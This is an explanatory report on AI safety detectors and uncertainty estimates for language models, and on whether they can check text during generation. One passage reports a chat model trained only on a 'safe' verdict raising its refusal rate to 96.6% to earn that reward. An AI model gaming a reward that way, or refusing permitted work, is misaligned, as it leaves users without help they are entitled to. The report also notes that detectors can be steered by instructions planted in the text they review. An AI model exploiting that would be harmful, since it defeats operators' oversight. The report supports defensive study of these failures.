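# Detectors and uncertainty estimates for language model safety, and why most of them work only after generation

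## How language models generate text and where safety checks can be placed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Chat assistants are language models with extra training in answering questions and following instructions. Some of their answers contain abuse or instructions for crimes, and some are wrong, so developers put automatic checks around the model. This report covers two kinds of check. Detectors are classifiers that judge text, and uncertainty estimates measure how unsure the model is of its output. Most of them take a finished answer as input. Whether they can be useful earlier depends on how the model generates the answer.

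### Generation, one token at a time

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The input, called a prompt, is the user's message, usually preceded by a system prompt in which the provider sets the model's role and tone. The model passes the prompt's tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector of numbers for every token. These vectors, called hidden states, hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far. The user never sees them.

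The model uses the last hidden state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model in this example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

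The next step, choosing a token from these probabilities, is called decoding. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster generation, lists the usual methods as background: taking the most probable token every time, or drawing one at random from an adjusted version of the distribution. One common adjustment is temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58, and unlikely words become even less likely. Ordinary code outside the neural network chooses the token, which is why an operator can interfere with the choice.

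The program appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a fresh distribution. With "all" in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77 in Jurafsky and Martin's example, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt *x* and a response of *T* tokens,

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁).

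The loop runs until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Researchers call this autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

Standard decoding never deletes a token. A model can write "sorry, that was wrong" later in the response, but the earlier tokens stay in the prefix (the part of the response generated so far). Every token in the prefix helps determine the next one, so a bad start tends to affect the rest of the response.

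Long responses take time to generate, so chat products commonly stream them, showing each piece of text as soon as it exists. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide *Streaming responses*, a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists". The guide warns that streaming makes moderation more difficult because a partial response may be harder to evaluate. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a more direct problem, which is that the user has already read part of the response before any check has run.

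### Harmful text and false text

Safety checks look for two kinds of failure. The first is harmful content, which is text that a provider does not want to deliver because it could hurt someone. OpenAI's moderation model, for instance, has categories for harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but none for false statements.

The other failure is false or unsupported content, which researchers mostly call hallucination. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations contradict known facts or are invented claims that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the instruction, a document in the prompt, or earlier reasoning in the same answer.

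Harm and factual error can occur separately. Accurate advice on how to shoplift is harmful. A wrong birth year for a minor composer is an error, but a harm classifier shouldn't flag it, and the sentence looks just like a correct one. A classifier can often judge harm from the words alone, because harm depends on what a reader could do with the text. Checking whether the text is true often requires more than the words, because truth depends on how the text compares with the world or a source document.

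A detector is a model trained on examples with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". It takes in text and returns a label or a harm score, and the operator decides what score is too high. Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard are all detectors, and *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) counts them among the moderators that work on complete text. A detector needs no information about the model that produced the text, so it could judge a forum post by a human in the same way.

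An uncertainty estimate uses signals from the model that gave the answer, such as its token probabilities, disagreement between its repeated answers, its hidden states, or its rating of its own answer. Kang and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to produce plausible but false answers when they are uncertain, so signs of uncertainty are evidence of error. The operator sets a threshold and flags any answer whose uncertainty exceeds it. A language model produces a new probability distribution at every token, unlike an ordinary classifier, which produces one over a fixed list of labels, so the designer has to decide how to combine these distributions into one number. Even a well-designed estimate will miss errors that the model makes confidently.

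### Three places for a check

Suppose a user asks whether mixing bleach and ammonia makes a good bathroom cleaner. It does not, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. In this example, the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.35 for "No" and 0.10 for everything else, and the model randomly samples "Yes". If no safety check interrupts generation, the response will be three sentences of false and dangerous encouragement.

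**After generation.** A post-generation check receives all three sentences and flags them, and the application shows a warning instead. The check has the most evidence at this stage because the response is complete. Li and colleagues describe the drawback, which depends on how the application delivers the text. If it holds the text back until the check is done, every user waits for the full response, including those whose answers were fine. If it streams the text and withdraws it afterwards, this user has already read the advice.

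A streaming check runs during generation and can stop it. It scores the text generated so far, again and again as the text grows. If the score crosses a threshold at "Yes, you can mix them", generation ends, and the user is left with half a sentence, perhaps an apology, and no answer to the question. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues study a similar monitor, which raises an alarm when an external model's score passes a threshold. The designer chooses how often a streaming check runs. *SentGuard* (2026) treats checking at every token and checking once at the end as the two extremes of one schedule, and places its own checks at the ends of sentences.

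**Steering** checks safety during generation and can change the next token. Before outputting the first token, the system scores the candidates, rates "Yes" as unsafe and removes it. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, which raises "No" from 0.35 to 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. The response now most likely begins with "No", and since later tokens depend on earlier ones, it will probably go on to mention the gas. The user still gets an answer. However, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing steering methods often alter responses that would have been safe anyway.

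Stopping and steering have quite different technical requirements, but people often confuse them because both work on unfinished text and both can be called "online" or "real-time". Some systems also do both. SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), monitors a model's reasoning and, when a step falls below a safety threshold, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" to redirect what follows. Stopping requires one score per prefix, and the check can run outside the model on the streamed text. Steering requires a way to compare possible continuations and control over the decoding step. A score that is good enough for stopping may be useless for steering, because when the model is choosing between "Yes" and "No", there is only one word to judge.

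### What a check can read

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need, and Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an operator sees only the text of the responses, but can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, typically the token probabilities or logits. White-box access adds the hidden states and other internals, and in practice requires the operator to run the model on its own machines.

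Papers define these terms differently. Both *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) use only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box. The first also notes that many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, so some customers cannot do even the simplest calculations with them. The three-level scheme is more useful here because a method that needs token probabilities is far easier to deploy than one that needs the hidden states.

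The access level a check needs is separate from where the check is placed. For example, a detector that reads streamed text works during generation but needs only black-box access. The access levels describe what an operator can read, but steering also requires the ability to change how the model generates text. A customer who receives every token probability but cannot alter the provider's decoding code still can't remove a "Yes".

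### Measuring how well a check works

Suppose an operator runs a detector on 1,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 unsafe responses and 900 safe ones, and flags 80 of the unsafe responses and 45 of the safe ones. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector that flags everything in a mostly safe set has a low F1.

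Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common unsafe responses are. If the same detector runs on 10,000 responses that include the same 100 unsafe ones, recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 5%, but 5% of the 9,900 safe responses is 495 false alarms. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Test sets tend to contain a lot of harmful text. In FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for their streaming monitor, about 44% of the roughly 29,000 responses are harmful. The share in ordinary traffic is presumably far smaller, so an F1 score from such a test set is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will face.

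Unlike these four measures, AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two false answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is popular in papers on uncertainty because many of the scores they study have no natural cut-off. However, it averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce far too many false alarms for any real product.

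None of these numbers measures how early a check flags an answer. A streaming check that flags the bleach answer at its last word has the same recall as one that flags it at the fifth, but only the second spares the user any of the answer. Evaluations of streaming checks therefore also need to measure how early the flags come.

### The claim of April 2024

On 12 April 2024 Xie and colleagues submitted *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, which contains a benchmark of eight detection and uncertainty methods and a pilot study on partial responses. In the introduction they describe existing methods of both kinds as "predominantly only suited for post-generation analysis", while in the abstract they say more mildly that the methods "predominantly concentrate on post-generation analysis".

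If researchers have merely concentrated on finished text, a few papers on unfinished text would be enough to correct the imbalance, but if the methods are suited only to finished text, something about them has to change before they work on unfinished text.

Either way, Xie and colleagues were describing the methods of their time. Streaming checks have since become a line of research, and researchers disagree about how to train them. Checks are commonly trained to find the first point at which a response has become unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) argues against this and instead trains a check to forecast harm before it appears. Commercial adoption has been uneven. According to OpenAI's streaming guide, whose code samples already use GPT-6 Astra, customers who request moderation scores with a streamed response receive them only once the full output is available. The following sections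 test the stronger wording, "only suited", against each kind of method.

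## Classifiers that judge finished responses

A detector applies a written policy to a piece of text. Many of the errors it makes once deployed come from the choice of policy and training examples. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and newer detectors beat it comfortably. It is still a good example to learn from because *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) documents every step of building it, and later developers kept the same basic approach.

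### From a written policy to a verdict

Llama Guard's policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. A guideline for each category explains what counts as unsafe. Some guidelines are strict. For example, when a user hints at suicide, even a supportive reply counts as unsafe if it doesn't link to health resources.

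To get examples, the team took opening messages from a dataset that Anthropic had collected and had an internal Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their faults, labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. About 53% of the replies were unsafe, but the categories were very uneven, with 4,292 replies under criminal planning and only 96 under self-harm. The team used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

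The detector is a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which the team trained to write a verdict. Its input template has four parts: the categories and their guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The correct output for the assistant's reply is "unsafe", followed on a new line by the code for criminal planning.

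The team also wanted the verdict to depend on the policy in the template, so for some training examples they deleted the violated category from the template and changed the label to "safe". Advice to steal a tiger then counts as unsafe only if the template contains a category that covers theft.

Since "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, the probability that the classifier's first output token is "unsafe" can serve as a harm score. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 would flag a reply that scores 0.8, while one who sets it at 0.9 would let it through. The application might then replace a flagged reply with a refusal, send it to a human reviewer, or just log it.

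### Moderation services and the first guard models

Before Llama Guard, developers mostly used tools built to moderate what people write online. Perspective API returns the probability that readers will find a text toxic, insulting, profane or threatening. OpenAI's moderation service scored eleven categories at the time. The classic design is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once, so that words at the end can affect how it represents words at the start. It outputs one number per category and generates no text. Encoders are small and fast, but their policy is usually encoded in the weights, so an operator who wants a different policy has to train a different model.

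Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the services by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On Meta's own test replies, Llama Guard scored 0.953, OpenAI's service 0.769 and Perspective 0.699. This test favored Llama Guard. Perspective has no category for weapons, for example, so its score of 0.048 on weapons is a poor measure of its quality. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service scored higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Llama Guard moved ahead, to 0.872, only after the team added descriptions of OpenAI's categories and a few examples to the template.

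Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, its toxicity classifier, after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure, because researchers had relied on one company's toxicity scores as a standard measure. Newer models still use the encoder design, including *GLiGuard* (2026), which takes the list of labels as part of its input.

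Other laboratories soon built their own models that write verdicts. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two from 2024. WildGuard, built on Mistral-7B, judges whether a user's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma 2, comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

### Qwen3Guard and its "controversial" class

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the largest of these efforts whose recipe has been published in detail. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes a verdict much as Llama Guard does, but it was trained on 1.19 million samples, 59% of them responses. People wrote and labelled some of the data, and models produced much of the rest.

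Chat models with safety training rarely write unsafe responses, so the team got them from base models, which lack that training. They generated prompts in similarly worded pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the detector would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the voted labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels.

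A yes-or-no label works poorly where reasonable policies differ, so the team added a third class, "controversial". They split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, to make one stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the second half, and the examples on which they disagreed were labelled "controversial". The team repeated this with the halves swapped, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct remaining errors, which added less than one point of F1 on responses. The class therefore marks examples on which two Qwen models disagree, and people might consider different examples controversial.

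An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team's F1 scores on English responses are below, in percent. The average for each Qwen3Guard mode is the simple mean of its column.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | ShieldGemma (9B) | ShieldGemma (27B) | PolyGuard (7B) | NemoGuard (8B) | WildGuard (7B) | Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | Qwen3Guard (8B), loose |
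|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 84.5 | 83.3 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 71.1 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 45.2 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 52.6 | 63.3 | 57.6 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 67.9 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | 89.8 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 63.4 | 86.2 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
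| WildGuardTest | 69.5 | 66.4 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Think | 72.0 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 81.1 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | 70.7 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

The Qwen3Guard team reports an average of 83.9 for the 8B model because it picks the better of the model's two modes for each test set, a choice no competing model gets. This hardly matters on responses, where Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. It makes a large difference on prompts, where the reported average is 90.0 but either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

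Mistral, a competitor, tested the same kinds of detectors on a wider mix of prompts and responses, and its results support the general ranking. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports average scores of 84.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, 69.1 for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7 for ShieldGemma-9B.

### How far policies differ

The scores vary as much across test sets as across detectors. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 89.8 on XSTest and 45.2 on SafeRLHF. Part of that gap may come from differences in difficulty or in the share of unsafe items, which both affect F1, so the table alone can't show that the test sets follow different policies.

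The two modes of Qwen3Guard are better evidence, because switching between them changes only the treatment of borderline text. On the Aegis prompts, strict mode scores 91.4 and loose mode 76.0, but on OpenAI's moderation prompts, strict mode scores 68.8 and loose mode 81.3. The people who labelled these test sets must therefore have treated borderline prompts differently. The gap between the modes is much smaller for responses. The Qwen team guesses that some developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer them safely, while others block them.

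Some policies include categories that others lack. Qwen3Guard has one for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the Qwen3Guard team's in-house Chinese test of such responses, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 90.4 in strict mode and WildGuard scores 17.7. WildGuard's low score is not very surprising, since its developers were working to a different policy.

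Detectors also disagree on individual items. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of text and images, researchers ran Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and a third model on the same requests and responses, and the verdicts frequently differed. They settled on five safety levels and reserved the safest and least safe for unanimous verdicts. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar problem in nine public datasets, which use different names for the same violation. The researchers relabelled all the data, accepted a label only when three models agreed on both the verdict and the category, and sent disputed conversations to human annotators.

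### Policies supplied at run time

If no single policy is correct, the operator could write one and give it to the detector along with the text. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues for this approach with an example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. Llama Guard already accepted new categories in its template, but newer models are designed around operator-written policies.

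In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a policy, reason about it in writing and give a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counts as correct only if its labels match under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. Requiring every label to match lowers the scores. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

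OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, and that the models' reasoning takes time and computing power. The written reasoning can also contain invented policy language, so it is not a reliable account of the operator's rules. OpenAI recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where label quality matters more than speed.

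Mistral's Shieldstral, from August 2026, does without the written reasoning. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain, the operator supplies a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and the 3-billion-parameter model answers with one token. The score uses only the logits of "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

With logits of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 0.82, well above the default threshold of 0.5.

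Shieldstral's training data pairs the same harmful text with different questions so that the model learns to attend to the question. A text that urges someone to burn a house down is labelled "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about a neighbouring category that it does not violate. Training used about 54.1 million samples. On a test with new categories, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard. On a related validation set, training on public datasets recast as questions raised the F1 from 0 to 61.1%, and adding model-written examples raised it to 84.4%. Most of the ability to follow an unfamiliar policy therefore came from the public data. The test texts are also model-written, and real policies are probably messier. *UniGuard* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since adding policy text to its training data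 raised its score on a benchmark with similar policies from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely helped on two others.

Much current work tries to keep the flexibility and remove the delay. *LPG* (2026) moves the reasoning from written text into internal vectors, and *AdaGuard* (2026) decides for each policy whether written reasoning is worthwhile. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) claims that the company's open model answers many policy questions in a single pass with roughly constant compute, which would suit operators with long rulebooks if independent tests confirm the claim.

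### Wrong labels, false alarms and new attacks

A flexible policy does not help if the training labels are wrong, and many seem to be. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new human annotators agreed with the original labels of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, on 72.5% of prompts. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 15.2% of prompts and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. They disagreed with the original labels more often on prompts that disguise their purpose. For *Protect* (2025), a model relabelled 48,218 samples and disagreed with about 21% of the existing labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators of BeaverTails, and every pair disagreed on 10 to 20% of samples.

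Careful annotators with different policies will also disagree, so a disagreement rate can't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Both limit what a benchmark can show. If a test set has 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses, and a tenth of each group is mislabeled, a perfect detector would score an F1 of only 0.90. A detector that had learned the annotators' habits could score higher, so a gap of a few points between two good detectors is hard to interpret.

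Developers respond by cleaning the data. Calvi and colleagues used a language model to check public labels and dropped the samples where its labels differed. They also trained Shieldstral with information about how strict each dataset was. The filtering presumably removes many plain mistakes, but it may also remove hard cases that the original annotators labeled correctly. The remaining data also reflects the filtering model's standard of harm.

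Classifiers also flag harmless text, which affects users who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures this with PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Llama Guard 3 and 4 correctly classify 94.8% and 93.2% of them as harmless but miss more harm on other test sets. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard catch more harm but do worse on PHTest. This looks like the usual trade-off between recall and false alarms, though results from the paper's own detector, LLaDA-Guard, suggest that some of it is avoidable. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a model can reconstruct a text when the text is assumed to be safe versus unsafe. It matches WildGuard's average F1 (84.91 against 84.83) with substantially fewer false alarms on PHTest.

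The Qwen team saw an extreme form of the same trade-off when they used their detector to train a chat model. When the "safe" verdict was the only reward, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing is an easy way to get that verdict. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals lowered the rate to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of the responses as safe.

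Detectors also lose accuracy on inputs unlike their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that all ten detectors tested were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, though the study used only 145 new prompts and tested no responses. Detectors that write out their verdicts can also be targeted by instructions in the text they review, because that text and the policy arrive in the same input. Inan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Llama Guard.

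Shifts in language are easier to address. On one multilingual benchmark of responses, WildGuard's F1 falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode falls only from 78.4 to 77.2. The Qwen team had machine-translated training data into 15 additional languages. PolyGuard, also built for many languages, is equally robust to the change.

### When unsafe responses are rare

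Even a detector with clean labels and a suitable policy can produce mostly false alarms in a consumer product, where unsafe responses may be very rare. If an operator has 100,000 responses a day and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be excellent by the standards of the table above, would flag about 90 unsafe responses and about 1,000 safe ones each day.

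Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe, and a detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe responses, or 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. An application that blocks every flagged response would withhold about eleven safe responses for every unsafe one. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

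If a second, slower check on the flagged responses confirms 90% of the unsafe ones and clears 95% of the safe ones, 81 unsafe and about 50 safe responses remain flagged. Precision rises to 62%, but overall recall drops from 90% to 81%. The gain will be smaller if both detectors misclassify the same texts, which is likely when they were trained on the same public datasets. OpenAI uses a roughly similar two-stage check, in which small, fast classifiers pick out the content that its internal reasoning model should assess. In some cases that model runs in the background while the user is already reading, so the company can still step in afterwards.

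### One label for the whole response

A training label may not show where a reply becomes unsafe. In the tiger answer, "Go to the zoo" is good advice for someone who likes tigers, and the answer becomes unsafe at "steal", but the red team's label covers the whole reply. A reply can also go from unsafe to safe. Under the self-harm guideline, a supportive reply to a suicidal user counts as unsafe until it links to health resources, which may well happen in the last sentence.

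The standard template has the same limit, because the detector receives the complete response and gives one verdict on all of it. In 2025, the Qwen team described both their generative detector and the mainstream open ones as tools that assess a response only after the model has finished it. They built a separate version of Qwen3Guard that judges every token of streamed text. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, also check text as it appears. If an operator cuts the tiger answer off after "Go to the zoo", Llama Guard will still score it, but the label in the training data applied to the full sentence, which ended with a theft.

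## Uncertainty measured from a single response

The uncertainty estimates that take the least compute need only one response from the model. Some combine the token probabilities the model computes anyway. Others ask the model a further question about what it has just written.

### Scores from the chosen tokens

Suppose a user asks where a little-known composer was born, and the model answers "Born in Lyon." That is four tokens, counting the full stop, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the four, or 0.137. For long answers the product becomes extremely small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sequence log-probability of a response with *T* tokens is

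log P(y | x) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T,

where p_t is the probability of the token at position *t*, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, the answer scores −0.11 − 0.22 − 1.61 − 0.05 = −1.99. Values further below zero mean more uncertainty.

Every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers look uncertain whatever their content. A 40-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.129, slightly worse than the Lyon answer. Length-normalised probability removes this effect by taking the geometric mean:

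exp((log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

The Lyon answer now scores 0.61 and the 40-token answer 0.95. Perplexity is 1 divided by this score, so the Lyon answer has a perplexity of 1.64. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity as a baseline.

Averaging also hides single uncertain tokens. If "Lyon" has probability 0.2 and the other 39 tokens in the answer each have probability 0.95, the length-normalised probability is 0.91, which is high even though the one token that matters was close to a guess. An alternative is to score the answer by its least likely token, for which −log p is 1.61.

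### Token entropy

The scores above use only the probability of the token that the model chose. Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position:

H_t = − Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

The four token probabilities of the Lyon answer are not enough to calculate entropy, which also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. If "Lyon" and four other cities each had a probability of 0.2, the entropy at "Lyon" would be log 5, or 1.61. If "Lyon" had 0.2 and "Paris" had 0.8, and the model sampled "Lyon", the entropy would be 0.50. The sequence log-probability is the same in both cases. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses both kinds of score as baselines and explains that high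 entropy means many continuations were plausible, while high perplexity means the token the model chose was unlikely.

The table below assumes the five-way split at "Lyon" and a single alternative at each of the other positions.

| Token | Probability | Log-probability so far | Length-normalised probability so far | Token entropy | Average entropy so far | Maximum entropy so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
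| Born | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| in | 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | −1.94 | 0.52 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.95 | −1.99 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.61 |

Average entropy is often called length-normalised entropy. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline and gives the usual reason for averaging, that total entropy depends on answer length.

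All of these scores can be computed after each token, before the answer is finished, and the entropy at a position can be computed even before the program chooses the token. The timing of the check can still change the result. If an operator flags any length-normalised probability below 0.55, a check after every token would stop this answer at "Lyon", but a check only after the full stop would let it through.

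The maximum has the opposite problem, since it can rise but never fall as the response grows. If each token in a correct response independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token response has a 63% chance of triggering a false alarm.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then contains the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True":

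P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, request to judge it).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.3 for "Born in Lyon", P(True) is 0.3, regardless of the probabilities of the original four tokens. Different wordings of the same claim affect P(True) less than they affect token probabilities, because the model scores a claim that is already written.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, story completion and code, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and larger models generally evaluated their answers better. However, evaluating their own answers was harder than evaluating other claims, because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Adding worked examples to the prompt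 mainly improved calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, about 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. The examples did less for AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The model writes "I am 80% sure", and the program records *c* = 0.80. This is the only score in this section that works when an interface returns only text. However, the model generates "80" like any other token, so the number need not match the token probabilities or how often the model answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues describe calibrated confidence in ordinary conversation as an eventual goal of their work.

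P(True) and stated confidence can only be measured once the model has made a claim, because a fragment like "Born in" is neither true nor false. A complete sentence is enough, so both methods can be used before a long response is finished. One of the baselines in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* prompts a model to judge single sentences from its own output. This requires an extra query for every sentence.

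Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, whether it will answer correctly. This score, called P(IK) for "I know", partly generalized from trivia to other tasks, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

### Why uncertain tokens are weak evidence of error

A model can be certain of a fact but uncertain how to word it. Suppose it answers a question about the first US president with "Washington" 40% of the time, "George Washington" 35% of the time and a full sentence naming him the other 25%. Every answer is right, but none has a probability above 40%. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by offering lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. In that format, the probabilities their largest models gave to answers were close to how often those answers were correct. For open questions, which have no lettered options, semantic entropy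 (covered in the next section) groups sampled answers by meaning instead.

Variation in style also adds to token entropy. There are many good ways to open an explanation, so entropy at the first word can be high even when no fact is at stake. Averaging entropy across the response gives that word the same weight as a date or a drug dose, so a chatty correct answer can score as more uncertain than a terse false one. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats token entropy as a measure of uncertainty about wording and semantic entropy as a measure of uncertainty about meaning.

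Confident mistakes are a harder problem, because better averaging cannot fix them. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model may give a guess a high probability because the guess fits patterns in its training data. If most composers in the data who studied in Paris were also born there, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the birthplace of a composer who studied there but was born elsewhere. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that when wrong answers have the same entropy distribution as right ones, no test based on entropy can distinguish them.

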